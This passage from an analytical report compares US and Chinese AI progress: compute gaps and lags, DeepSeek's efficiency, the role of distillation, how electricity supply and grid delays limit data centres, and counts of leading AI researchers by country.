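| 6 to 1 (chips available for use, end of 2025) | 13.4 | 15.5 | 19.6 |
| 7 to 1 (chips located in each country, 2022 to 2026) | 14.5 | 16.8 | 21.3 |
| 14 to 1 (chips owned, end of 2025) | 19.7 | 22.8 | 28.8 |

Compute for the largest training runs has grown 4 to 5 times a year, but Epoch AI has little data on closed models after early 2025. OpenAI's total compute grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, and Epoch AI expects similar growth this year. The world's stock of AI compute only tripled in 2025. The leading laboratories can't outgrow the rest of the industry forever, so their growth will probably slow towards the world rate. If their compute only tripled each year, the same sevenfold gap would represent about 21 months of American growth.

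These figures compare national totals, but a developer trains a model with its own chips. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot AI used 4.2 × 10^24 operations to train Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025. Its rough estimate for GPT-5, released three months earlier, is 6.6 × 10^25, or 16 times as many. Under the formula, that ratio corresponds to a lag of 21 to 24 months. But on Epoch AI's index, Kimi K2 Thinking scored between the best American models of March and April 2025, so it lagged by about seven months.

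The formula overstates the lag because it assumes that Chinese developers use old methods. A laboratory with the compute of 2024 can still use the training techniques of 2026. xAI used about 80 times as much compute for Grok 3, released in February 2025, as Moonshot AI used for Kimi K2 Thinking nine months later, yet Grok 3 has the lower score.

Suppose, for illustration, that better methods triple what developers can get from each unit of compute every year, and that Chinese developers learn of them at once. American compute also grows 4 to 5 times a year, so the two together give American developers a 12- to 15-fold gain each year. Chinese developers would be behind only in compute, and a sevenfold gap would put them ln 7 / ln 15 to ln 7 / ln 12 years behind, or about nine months. If each new method took three months to reach China, the lag would be 10 or 11 months.

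Methods spread quickly because researchers publish papers and change employers, and because a new product shows competitors what is possible even when its maker keeps the details secret. Open-weight releases also let Chinese laboratories inspect and build on the best model that any of them has published.

### How each country divides its compute

No Chinese developer controls anything close to the national total. Epoch AI estimates that five American laboratories used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

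| Laboratory | Compute used in December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

ChinaTalk estimates that all Chinese organisations together had 2.8 million H100-equivalents available. OpenAI alone had more than 60% of that amount. Huxiu cites a more recent calculation that OpenAI has the equivalent of 1.8 million Nvidia B300 chips, more than 36 times as much as DeepSeek. A 36-fold gap equals 27 to 31 months of growth in compute. Even if DeepSeek learned of every new method immediately, the illustration above would still put it 16 or 17 months behind. The quick spread of methods can therefore explain the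 gap between the two countries better than the gap between their leading laboratories. Something else must be helping DeepSeek, or extra compute must add less and less to a model's ability.

China spreads its chips over many developers. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American developers with a changing group of dozens in China. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) describes how Meituan, a food delivery company, trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. DeepSeek reportedly had about 16,000 Huawei chips. Spreading the chips lets more teams try different ideas, and open-weight releases let other teams copy what works. But spreading them also leaves the strongest teams with less compute for each attempt.

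Concentrating chips in one project could shorten the lag considerably. If one Chinese project had received a third of the 2.8 million H100-equivalents, it would have had more than half as much compute as OpenAI at the end of 2025, a gap equivalent to only about five months. The Chinese government has been trying to pool computing power since 2022 through a national network that works somewhat like an electricity grid, according to *Securing the AGI Laurel*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. The network can send separate jobs to idle chips, but it can't easily turn distant sites into one training cluster. Chips from different Chinese makers also use different software, connections and number formats. Pooling would also require companies to give up chips that serve their own customers.

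Chips rented abroad make up more than a third of the 2.8 million. If Chinese developers lost all of them under the new American rule and American developers used them instead, the compute gap would grow by the equivalent of about four months.

### DeepSeek and efficient models

DeepSeek became the best-known example of achieving more with fewer resources when it released its R1 model in January 2025. Epoch AI described R1 as a rival to OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. The release alarmed investors, and American technology shares lost about $1 trillion in value.

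The dispute over DeepSeek's costs began with V3, the model on which R1 was built. DeepSeek reported that V3's final training run took 2.788 million chip-hours, which comes to about $5.6 million at $2 an hour. The number of hours is believable because Epoch AI estimates that the training took 3.4 × 10^24 operations, which means each chip would have run at about 17% of its rated 8-bit speed, and many training runs achieve a higher percentage.

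DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for V3 excluded earlier research and experiments, though many readers took it as the cost of building the model. Cunningham thinks a final training run may use a fifth or less of a project's compute. On that basis, V3 would have needed at least $28 million of computing time, before salaries. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost more than $1 billion. These figures are compatible because a company can own expensive equipment and still complete a single run cheaply.

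Much of the saving came from dividing the model into "experts", only a few of which are active at a time. The usual estimate of training computation is six operations per active parameter per token (a word or part of a word) of training data. Meituan's LongCat has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which only about 48 billion are active. Training it on 35 trillion tokens therefore took about 10^25 operations, a thirty-third of what it would have taken with every parameter active. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active. Assuming the same amount of data, Cunningham estimates that its training took 2.4 × 10^25 operations, close to the number OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2023.

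DeepSeek's work in 2026 has focused on cost, Huawei chips and agents. It released a preview of V4 in April and adapted the model to Huawei's Ascend chips. CAISI found V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. At the end of July, DeepSeek updated V4 Flash, its smaller model, without changing the design or size. DeepSeek says further training after the initial stage was enough for the small model to beat the April version of V4 Pro on several agent and coding tests.

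Efficient designs don't give China a lasting advantage, because American developers can use them too, especially when Chinese companies publish the details. If both sides double what they get from each chip, the ratio between them stays the same. Chinese models' price advantage has already weakened. Huxiu reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol now scores 57 on the Artificial Analysis index at an average cost of $1.01 per task, while Z.ai's GLM-5.4 scores 42 at $5.08.

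### How much does distillation help?

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many requests, keeps the good answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This costs much less than discovering the answers on its own, because the stronger model's developer has already paid for the trial and error. In a Hoover Institution essay, Dan Wang credits distillation with keeping Chinese engineers close behind American laboratories "for a while".

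The Decoder, a technology news site, suggests that distillation explains why Kimi K3 does well on standard tests but badly on cyberattacks. Anthropic's safety filters block advanced requests for help with attacks, so a developer copying Claude's answers would collect few examples of that skill. CAISI and UK AISI switched off such filters when they tested the American models, so they measured abilities that outsiders can't easily copy.

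Other results fit this explanation less well. No safety filter should stop a model from translating a program into another language, yet Chinese models are far behind on PortBench. CAISI also found GLM-5.2 four months behind in cyber tasks and six months behind overall, but if blocked answers were the main obstacle, one would expect the gap to be larger in cyber tasks. A shortage of compute for practising long tasks could explain the weakness in both areas.

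American developers acted more forcefully against distillation in late 2026. Ahmed lists a "distillation crackdown" among the pressures on Chinese laboratories, and Huxiu calls the measures a blockade. A developer can hide its model's step-by-step reasoning, limit how many requests each customer sends, or close accounts that appear to be collecting training data. Distillation is hard to stop completely because a customer can spread requests over many accounts or use a reseller.

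The wider gap in December is weak evidence that the crackdown works, because the new limits on rented chips arrived in November and American companies released several strong models at about the same time. Developers also need months to turn collected answers into a finished model, so the crackdown's effect should be clearer in Chinese models released in 2027.

Comparing different kinds of tasks would be more informative. If distillation was important, Chinese models should lose ground mainly on tasks that American models perform freely for the public, such as coding and mathematics, and less on tasks that safety filters already blocked. Researchers could also watch developers in Europe or the United States that publish open-weight models and can buy all the Nvidia chips they can afford. If those that had relied on distillation also slowed down, a chip shortage could not explain their slowdown.

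### Where scarce compute still hurts

Developers with fewer chips can run fewer experiments. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 of Huawei's new Ascend 950DT chips could complete a training run the size of Kimi K3's in about 49 days, with a range of 33 to 146. The same number of Nvidia GB300s could theoretically do it in five. If the final run takes a fifth of the project's computing time, the whole project would occupy the Huawei cluster for about eight months. A team that waits that long for results has fewer chances to correct mistakes before its competitors release their next model.

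DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, described the chip shortage to investors in July, in a private discussion that later leaked. He reportedly said that DeepSeek had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei chips, which he equated with about 4,000 of Nvidia's recent B-series chips. Cunningham finds that four-to-one ratio reasonable for running finished models. For training, one Nvidia GB300 does the work of eight to ten Huawei chips, so the same allocation would be equivalent to only 1,600 to 2,000 GB300s. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI still seem to keep their Nvidia chips for the most important training.

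Reinforcement learning, which developers use to teach models to work as agents, also needs a lot of compute. The model attempts a task many times, a grading system scores the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Most of the computing time is spent generating the attempts, and Huawei's chips are better suited to that than to the initial training. But each attempt at a long task can take a lot of compute. UK AISI and CAISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at the simulated cyberattack. A million attempts of that length would take 100 trillion tokens, which DeepSeek's 16,000 Huawei chips would need three to five weeks to generate with V4 Pro at full capacity. This may be one reason Chinese models are weakest on long tasks.

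Serving customers takes up chips that DeepSeek could otherwise use for research. Cunningham estimates that its paying customers use 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day. The Huawei chips could realistically process 11 to 17 trillion a day if most requests went to the small V4 Flash, but only 3 to 5 trillion if all of them went to V4 Pro. DeepSeek can therefore serve fewer people with its best model than with the weaker one.

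Research now uses more compute because laboratories give much of the work to AI agents. Huxiu reports that the average OpenAI researcher's agents now do 5.7 working days' work each day, up from half a day's, and that Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's research and development, up from less than 1%. A laboratory with few chips can hire more people, but it can't give each of them as many agents.

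## Does China's electricity make up for its shortage of chips?

China's electricity does not make up for its shortage of chips, because China already has more power than its chips can use. By 2030 it could supply AI data centres with about 2.7 times as much electricity as the United States could, but its chips need about 2.5 times as much energy as American chips to do the same work. Power matters more as a limit on American growth, and could start to hold back the whole American AI industry around 2028 if data centres' demand keeps doubling every year.

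### Capacity, generation and firm power

China generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2025, about a third of the world's total and 2.4 times as much as the United States, according to *China's electricity advantage in the AI race* (Yew and Wen, 2026). The Chinese government plans to add 1,500 gigawatts of generating capacity between 2026 and 2030, more than the European Union has today.

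A power plant's capacity is the most it can produce at one moment, while its generation is what it produces over a period. China generated an average of about 1,210 gigawatts in 2025, and the United States about 500. Comparisons of new capacity overstate China's advantage, because two-thirds of the 1,500 gigawatts it plans to add is renewable. If the renewable sources ran at 20% of capacity on average and the other new plants at 50%, together they would average 450 gigawatts. That would still be nearly 90% of what the United States generates now, though most of it would go to factories, homes and vehicles.

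Data centres run day and night, so they need firm power, which the grid can deliver at any hour, including on a windless winter evening. China gets much of its firm power from coal. Rhodium Group notes that China has recently added roughly 100 gigawatts of coal capacity a year, and that most plants run well under half the time. Running them more would produce a lot of extra electricity, but some are idle only when demand is low or solar output is high, and the grid already needs them at its busiest hours.

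Fortune (2025) reported a much larger surplus. David Fishman, who analyses China's power sector, told the magazine that the country's reserve margin had never fallen below 80 to 100%. The reserve margin is the capacity a grid has beyond its highest demand, as a percentage of that demand. Regional grids in the United States typically have a margin of about 15%.

Fishman's figure must include power that isn't always available. China's peak demand must be higher than its average of 1,210 gigawatts, so a margin of 80% would leave at least 970 gigawatts unused at the busiest hour of the year. Rhodium Group finds less than a third of that available for data centres in 2030. Growth in other uses will absorb some of today's surplus by then, but the likelier explanation for the gap is that Fishman's figure counts solar and wind at full capacity. By that count, a grid with a peak demand of 100 gigawatts,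 100 gigawatts of coal plants and 90 gigawatts of solar panels would have a 90% margin, even though it would have no spare power after sunset. Fishman is more convincing when he says that China treats data centres as a convenient way to use up its oversupply.

### How much of the advantage do weaker chips use up?

Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, published in August 2026, estimates how much firm power each country could give AI data centres in 2030. It counts new and existing plants that can supply electricity for $80 per megawatt-hour (8 cents per kilowatt-hour) or less, then allows for growth in other demand and for shortages of grid equipment. China could power 280 gigawatts of data centres, more than twice as much as the United States could.

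Rhodium Group shows the American figure only on a chart, but its country scores allow an estimate. The scores run from 0 to 4 in proportion to a country's share of the world total. For energy, China scores 1.6, or 40%, and the United States scores 0.6, or 15%. If China's 40% is 280 gigawatts, the American 15% is 105 gigawatts. Because the scores have only one decimal place, the American figure could be anywhere from 93 to 117 gigawatts.

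China's advantage therefore disappears if its chips need about 2.7 times (280 ÷ 105) as much energy as American chips for the same work. Allowing for rounding, the break-even ratio is between 2.4 and 3.0. Rhodium Group uses a ratio of 2.5, based on a comparison of Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72. At that ratio, China's 280 gigawatts would do the work of about 110 gigawatts of American hardware, nearly the same as the United States' 105.

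| Energy China's hardware needs for the same work (American hardware = 1) | China's 280 GW, expressed as American hardware | Comparison with 105 GW in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (if China could buy the same chips) | 280 GW | China has 2.7 times as much |
| 1.9 (Horinger against OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025) | About 147 GW | China has 1.4 times as much |
| 2.5 (Rhodium Group's assumption) | About 112 GW | China has 7% more |
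| 2.7 | About 105 GW | Level |
| 4 | 70 GW | The United States has 1.5 times as much |

The ratio of 1.9 is lower than Rhodium Group's because OpenAI's fleet included many older Nvidia chips. The newest hardware is a better guide to future data centres, and the ratio for that hardware will probably rise over the next year or so. Epoch AI projects that Huawei's Horinger site will have 351 megawatts of computing equipment in early 2028, about twice as much as now, but that its compute per megawatt will fall from about 480 H100-equivalents to 400, probably because Huawei's new Ascend 950 performs fewer 8-bit operations than the older 910C.

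American hardware, by contrast, is becoming more efficient. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40% a year. If Nvidia keeps up that pace while Huawei's sites follow the path projected for Horinger, a ratio of 2.5 today would pass 4 by early 2028. The faster chips Huawei plans after the 950 could lower the ratio again if their power use rises more slowly than their speed. To stay below the break-even ratio in 2030, Chinese hardware would have to become about 38% more efficient each year until then.

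This calculation assumes that China could fill 280 gigawatts of data centres with chips. At Horinger's current efficiency, that would take more than 100 million H100-equivalents. Huawei will make about 880,000 this year, which together need only about 2 gigawatts. In Epoch AI's most optimistic case, Huawei might make 18 million in 2030, but even those would need less than 50 gigawatts.

Forecasts of actual construction are accordingly modest. Rystad Energy's *China's data center capacity set to top 60 GW by 2030* forecasts more than 60 gigawatts for data centres of every kind, little more than a fifth of what Rhodium Group thinks China could power for AI alone. Energy Connects' *Rystad*, a news report on the forecast, gives capacity of 32 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and a prediction that data centres will use about 2.3% of China's electricity in 2030. If all 60 gigawatts ran AI on Chinese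 chips, they would do as much computing as 24 gigawatts of American hardware.

Individual projects show the same mismatch between power and chips. In August, the Chinese green technology company Envision opened a campus in Ulanqab, an Inner Mongolian city with cheap land, cheap electricity and a cool climate. The campus has a planned capacity of 2 gigawatts, according to Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek's Ulanqab pivot taps China's energy strengths, natl plan* (2026). Using that capacity for hardware like Horinger's would take about as many chips as Huawei will produce in 2026.

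### Why American data centres wait for power

The United States has fuel, land and money for new power plants, but connecting them to the grid is slow. Before a plant or a large data centre can connect, the grid operator has to study how it would change the flow of power and decide whether the network needs upgrades. The median wait for a power plant has risen from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months, according to the magazine Works in Progress. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* reports that data centres in Northern Virginia, the world's largest market for them, wait up to seven years for power.

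Equipment is also scarce. Transformers change the voltage of electricity so that it can travel long distances and then enter a building safely. American factories don't make enough of them, and the country imports many, some from China. NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy* puts the wait for a transformer at four to five years. Foley & Lardner's *The Great Power Up* describes the markets for gas turbines and large gas engines as even tighter. Yew and Wen cite an International Energy Agency estimate that new transmission lines take four to eight years to build in advanced economies.

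Developers planned to open about 12 gigawatts of data centres in the United States in 2026, but NYU DRI reports that they have delayed or cancelled nearly half of that capacity. OpenAI's Stargate project is planned to reach more than 9 gigawatts by 2029, and Epoch AI found 0.3 gigawatts in operation in April. Most of the other sites were under construction, so that gap reflects how recently work on them began as much as any lack of power.

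Local opposition has become a further obstacle. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures restricting their construction, according to a CNBC count relayed in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, and that opponents cite utility bills, water use and air pollution.

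The complaint that data centres raise electricity bills has some basis. Wholesale electricity prices in mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states rose 76% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, and an independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the rise to data centres, according to Epoch AI's guide *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026). The guide also notes that retail prices in states with many data centres often rose less than the national average between 2020 and 2025, because new customers can share the cost of a network that already has room for them.

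Forty-one local votes will not stop a national industry, since a developer can usually look for another town, but each move requires new permits and a new place in the queue. State politics could matter more. DIGITIMES's *China's AI data center catch-up hinges on three US policy scenarios* (2026) argues that the Democrat Gina Hinojosa's victory in the Texas governor's race adds uncertainty for projects that grid connections and environmental reviews had already delayed. Even before the election, Texas's grid operator was forecasting a power shortfall for the summer of 2028, according to Works in Progress.

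### How much power will American data centres need?

Data centres use about 4.5% of American electricity today, according to *US data centers' electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says* (Marshall, 2026). Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2026) projects that their share will reach 11.8% in 2030, with a range of 9.5% to 15.3%. The laboratory builds its estimate from planned shipments of computing equipment, so it depends less on developers' announcements.

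S&P Global (2026) instead measures demand in gigawatts of grid power. It expects data centres to need 183 gigawatts in 2030, up from 64 in 2025. Less than a year earlier, it had forecast 117. These figures look far higher than Berkeley's, partly because a grid must be able to meet a data centre's highest demand, while a share of annual electricity reflects average use. If S&P Global is right about demand and Rhodium Group is right about supply, data centres would need nearly 80 gigawatts that Rhodium Group does not count. Not all of that shortfall would affect AI, because S&P Global includes ordinary cloud computing and cryptocurrency mining.

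The Niskanen Center, an American think tank, calculated that the US grid would have to provide 103 to 197 gigawatts more at its busiest times by 2030. The total includes 33 to 109 gigawatts for new data centre demand, a range taken from nine expert projections in a Department of Energy survey. It also includes 51 gigawatts for growth in demand from homes, factories and other users, plus a reserve margin.

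The United States added 51 gigawatts of capacity in 2024. Five years at that pace would add 255 gigawatts. To meet Niskanen's range, 40 to 77% of that would have to be available at peak times, not counting the capacity needed to replace plants that close. Gas plants could provide that share, but solar panels could not unless they had enough batteries to cover the evening. McKinsey's *Powering AI* likewise says that a short-term shortage of power is likely and that there is little risk of building too much.

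Such forecasts can still be too high. Developers often ask several utilities for power before they choose a site, so one data centre can appear in more than one queue. Mytton, in *AI data center energy in 2026*, treats an announced data centre as a claim on power and land that may never lead to electricity use. He also distrusts the most extreme forecasts, because companies have a strong financial reason to make their hardware more efficient.

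### Ways around the grid

A developer that can't get a grid connection can generate its own power. xAI used gas turbines to bring a 140-megawatt data centre into operation in 122 days. University of Houston researchers report that utilities increasingly require big cloud companies to bring their own power or sign firm supply contracts before connecting them to the grid.

Generating power from gas on site spares developers the wait for a grid connection, but they must still wait for turbines. It also pollutes the surrounding area. Ostrovsky cites research that found a sharp rise in nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate lung disease, in parts of Memphis after xAI installed its turbines there. Solar panels with batteries are cleaner, but today's battery systems usually run down after a few hours.

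Flexible demand could free more power than any other quick measure. Grid operators build for the few busiest hours of the year, so much of their equipment has spare capacity the rest of the time. Ostrovsky reports that the American grid would have room for another 76 gigawatts if data centres cut their annual consumption by 0.25% by partly shutting down during those hours. The Council on Foreign Relations cites a Duke University report that estimates the potential at roughly 100 gigawatts, without new power plants or network upgrades.

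A cut of 0.25% equals 22 hours a year of complete shutdown, or 44 hours at half power. For a one-gigawatt data centre that costs $8.5 billion a year, the lost computing time would be worth about $21 million, a small price for an earlier connection. The obstacles are technical and contractual, since a training run has to pause safely and customers expect their AI services to work on the hottest day of the year. S&P Global points out that spare generating capacity may also be in the wrong place, with no transmission line to carry it to the data centre.

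Developers can also spread their computing over several sites. Epoch AI expects the largest training runs of 2030 to draw between 4 and 16 gigawatts, while the biggest American power plant has a capacity of about 7 gigawatts. Its study of decentralised training described how a 10-gigawatt run could use a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. This avoids the limits of any single site but does not reduce the total power needed.

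American companies' remaining option is to build abroad. eWeek's *AI Data Center Power Demand Is Testing the Grid* reports a US government advisory board's warning that some companies were considering foreign sites in case American power took too long. Rhodium Group's scores imply that American allies in the G7, plus South Korea, Taiwan and a few others, could power about 120 gigawatts of AI data centres in 2030. If American companies could use all of it, they would have around 225 gigawatts in total, twice what China's supply is worth at a ratio of 2.5.

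In practice, local companies and governments would want much of that power for themselves. Foreign sites also bring political risk. Epoch AI judged in April that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, caused by the war in Iran, could slow data centre construction and disrupt investment from the Gulf states.

### What cheap power saves

The economist Andy Xie argues in *US-China AI war boils down to a contest over electricity* (2026) that electricity will decide whether the United States or China leads in AI. He reasons that AI models are becoming interchangeable, so customers will choose by price, and that the price of AI services depends on the supply and cost of electricity.

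Cheaper electricity would do little to reduce the cost of AI computing. Epoch AI's figures put electricity at about 7% of the annual cost of an American AI data centre, so even free power would make computing only about 7% cheaper. Cutting the price from 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour to 5 would save less than 3%.

Chinese operators would save even less, because their chips use more energy for the same work. Suppose a Chinese data centre needed 2.5 times as much electricity as a one-gigawatt American one to do the same work, and paid 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. Its power would cost about $890 million a year, about 50% more than the American site's $590 million. The two bills would match only if the Chinese price fell to 3.3 cents. China's cheap power is better seen as partly offsetting the inefficiency of its chips than as making its AI cheap.

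Electricity would matter more to prices if chips became much cheaper or lasted much longer. If everything except electricity cost half as much, electricity's share of the total cost in Epoch AI's example would rise from 7% to about 13%. Even then, differences in the price and efficiency of chips would affect the cost of AI services more than differences in the price of electricity.

The same figures show why American companies care more about getting power quickly than cheaply. Leaving a one-gigawatt data centre idle for a month would waste about $660 million in equipment and other fixed costs, more than the price of a year's electricity. Paying twice the usual price for power would raise a company's total costs by only 7%.

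This willingness to pay is the main reason Ostrovsky thinks the United States will "probably" keep up with demand from data centres. American electricity generation has barely grown for decades, but demand has barely grown either, so the slow growth is weak evidence of how fast companies could build if customers paid more. The same willingness to pay means that Rhodium Group's estimate of 105 gigawatts may be too low, because it leaves out power that costs more than 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Higher prices can't immediately shorten the wait for transformers, though, and they give local opponents another reason to object if households end up paying part of the cost.

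### The "electron gap"

OpenAI made electricity a political issue in September 2025. Its *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025) pointed out that China added 429 gigawatts of power capacity in 2024, equal to a third of total US capacity, and called the difference between the two countries the "electron gap". The following month, OpenAI (2025) called for a national target of 100 gigawatts of new capacity a year in a letter to the White House, about twice what the United States added in 2024.

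OpenAI stands to gain from faster permits and more public support for power plants, and its comparison uses capacity, the measure on which China looks best. But it was writing about the danger to American growth, and the queues for connections and equipment show that this danger is real.

Yew and Wen report that Elon Musk predicted China's computing power would one day "far exceed the rest of the world", partly because its electricity supply is larger and growing faster. For that to happen, China would also need the chips. Today another power plant would greatly help an American company whose chips are in storage for lack of power, but not a Chinese company that has spare power and no chips.

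*China or US, who has the ticket to the finals* (Li, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, calls electricity "Washington's shortest stave". A barrel holds only as much water as its shortest stave allows, and the comparison applies equally to China, whose shortest stave is chips.

CSIS's *The Rise of "Watt's Law"* proposes that AI capability grows with the available power multiplied by improvements across the whole computing system, which can be measured in tokens (pieces of text) per joule of energy. Under this formula, Rhodium Group's figures would make the two countries about equal, because China would have 2.7 times as much power as the United States but get only 40% as much computing from each unit of it. However, the formula assumes that there are enough chips to use all the available power. That assumption fits the United States better than China, because American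 companies can buy chips for nearly all the power they can get.

Musk's forecast would become more plausible if the United States allowed large sales of advanced chips to China. Each gigawatt in China would then support as much computing as one in America, and China's advantage would be the full 2.7 to 1. American export controls therefore limit both the number of chips China has and the usefulness of its electricity. A breakthrough in Chinese chipmaking would also make the forecast more plausible, but only if the new chips were both plentiful and efficient.

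### When could power become the binding constraint?

Power already limits AI in particular places, such as Northern Virginia. It would limit American AI as a whole if chip deliveries and investment kept growing faster than the supply of electricity. Developers with chips and money would then be unable to find enough sites with power anywhere in the country.

Epoch AI estimates that running all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would take about 30 gigawatts, including cooling and other equipment. If the United States accounted for 72% of that, matching its share of AI compute, its AI data centres needed about 22 gigawatts. How soon they would reach Rhodium Group's 105 gigawatts depends on how fast demand grows. The last column of the table adds the 76 gigawatts that flexible demand might free, assuming none of it is already in Rhodium Group's figure.

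| Yearly growth in power demand from the end of 2025 | Demand reaches 105 GW | Demand reaches 181 GW, with flexible data centres |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | Autumn 2030 | Spring 2032 |
| 60% | Spring 2029 | Mid-2030 |
| 100% | Spring 2028 | Early 2029 |

Ostrovsky expects American AI data centres to need as much as 100 gigawatts by the end of the decade, which implies growth of just under 40% a year. But the same guide describes their power requirements as roughly doubling every year, which would bring demand to 100 gigawatts in early 2028.

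Spending plans support the faster rate for now. The amount American companies expect to invest in 2026 and 2027 would pay for about 48 gigawatts of servers, or 62 gigawatts of total demand with cooling and other overheads. That would raise the total from 22 gigawatts at the end of 2025 to 84, close to the 88 that two years of doubling would give. The true figure will be lower, because some of the money will go to foreign sites and to things other than AI. Even so, American data centres could use up most of the 105 gigawatts by the end of 2028, and Rhodium Group does not expect that much to be available until 2030.

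Power is therefore likely to become the binding constraint in 2028 or 2029 if investment holds up, Nvidia and its competitors deliver the chips they plan, and waits for turbines and grid connections stay as long as they are now. A shortage of memory chips or a fall in investment would push the date back, because developers would run out of chips or money first. An early sign would be a longer delay between buying chips and switching them on. Epoch AI now assumes this delay is about three months.

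Reaching the limit would slow the growth of American AI but not stop it. If hardware keeps becoming 40% more efficient each year, a data centre that replaces three-year-old chips with new ones gets about 2.7 times as much compute from the same power. China would gain ground during such a slowdown only as fast as it could make, buy or rent chips.

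## Who has the stronger researchers, and how much do they count?

More of the world's leading AI researchers now work in China than in the United States, though the United States had more in 2022. China's lead is much larger when researchers are counted by where they took their first degree, because many who studied in China later moved to America. Extra researchers speed up progress, but probably by less than extra chips do. On one set of assumptions, two to four times as many researchers would make progress 1.4 to 1.9 times as fast, while five times as much compute would make it about 2.4 times as fast.

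### Counts by origin and by workplace

The longest series of comparable figures covers researchers who published at NeurIPS, an annual AI conference that accepts about a quarter of submissions. MacroPolo, an American think tank that closed in 2025, recorded where these researchers had earned their undergraduate degrees and where they worked, using papers from 2019 and 2022. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026, extended the series to 2025 with a sample of more than 10,000 authors. The Economist separately applied MacroPolo's method to a random sample of 600 papers from the same conference, with almost 4,000 authors.

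Broader counts include people who never publish at NeurIPS. Digital Science, a company that analyses research data, counts 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), a Chinese news article.

| What the estimate counts | Year | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS authors by workplace (Carnegie Endowment) | 2022 | 27% | 46% |
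| NeurIPS authors by workplace (Carnegie Endowment) | 2025 | 41% | 34% |
| NeurIPS authors by workplace (The Economist) | 2025 | 37% | 32% |
| NeurIPS authors by undergraduate degree (Carnegie Endowment) | 2025 | 57% | 13% |
| NeurIPS authors by undergraduate degree (The Economist) | 2025 | 51% | 12% |
| Active AI researchers (Digital Science) | Reported in 2026 | 51,000 | 14,000 |

The two NeurIPS studies differ by up to six points, but both put China ahead. The figures for 2022 are also uncertain by a few points. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, give 42% for the United States and 28% for China that year. Whichever figures are used, an American lead of at least 14 points became a Chinese lead of 5 to 7 points within three years.

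Kaiming He's career shows why the method of counting matters. He studied at Tsinghua University in Beijing, took a doctorate in Hong Kong and joined Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing. There he co-wrote the paper on ResNet, a way of training very deep neural networks. *Nature* ranks the paper as the most cited of this century. He is now a professor at MIT and also works for Google DeepMind. He counts towards China by undergraduate degree but towards the United States by current workplace. While he was at Microsoft in Beijing, he would have counted towards China by location but towards the United States by his employer's headquarters.

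These studies use the country of a researcher's first degree as a stand-in for origin and don't record citizenship, so a Chinese student who earned a bachelor's degree at MIT counts as American. Their origin figures therefore mainly measure how many future researchers each country's universities train.

The Carnegie Endowment also reports that the United States had a net gain of 2,145 researchers in 2025 and China a net loss of 1,729. In a sample of 10,280 authors, about 3,500 worked in the United States and about 1,340 had taken their first degree there, a difference of roughly 2,160. The US net gain therefore reflects moves over whole careers rather than in a single year, and many of those researchers may have moved a decade or more ago.

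Stanford HAI tracks people who publish AI research or create AI models and patents. It found that their net inflow to the United States fell from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025, both as twelve-month averages. The data leave out researchers in China, so Stanford HAI's statement that the United States has more AI talent than any other country does not take China into account.

China has gained ground mostly by keeping its own graduates. The Carnegie Endowment found that 69% of authors with a Chinese first degree worked in China in 2025, up from 57% in 2022. Those working in China make up about 39% of all authors and roughly 96% of the leading researchers in China. The United States kept 89% of its graduates, but they account for only about a third of the leading researchers working there.

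### What conference papers miss

Chinese academics often need papers at top conferences to win promotion, The Economist notes, and Chinese companies that release open-weight models are also more willing to publish. Many of the best researchers in America work at companies that keep their methods secret. If one in six elite researchers in the United States had stopped publishing and so gone uncounted, and none in China had, the United States would really have about 41 for every 41 in China, not 34. Secrecy could therefore account for China's whole lead when researchers are counted by where they work.

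But secrecy could not explain the whole change since 2022. For secrecy alone to have turned that year's American lead into today's figures, more than half of the elite researchers in the United States would have had to stop publishing. The shift also appears outside NeurIPS. The Star's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026) reports that mainland China and Hong Kong together supplied more than half of the papers at another international AI conference, while the United States supplied about 32%.

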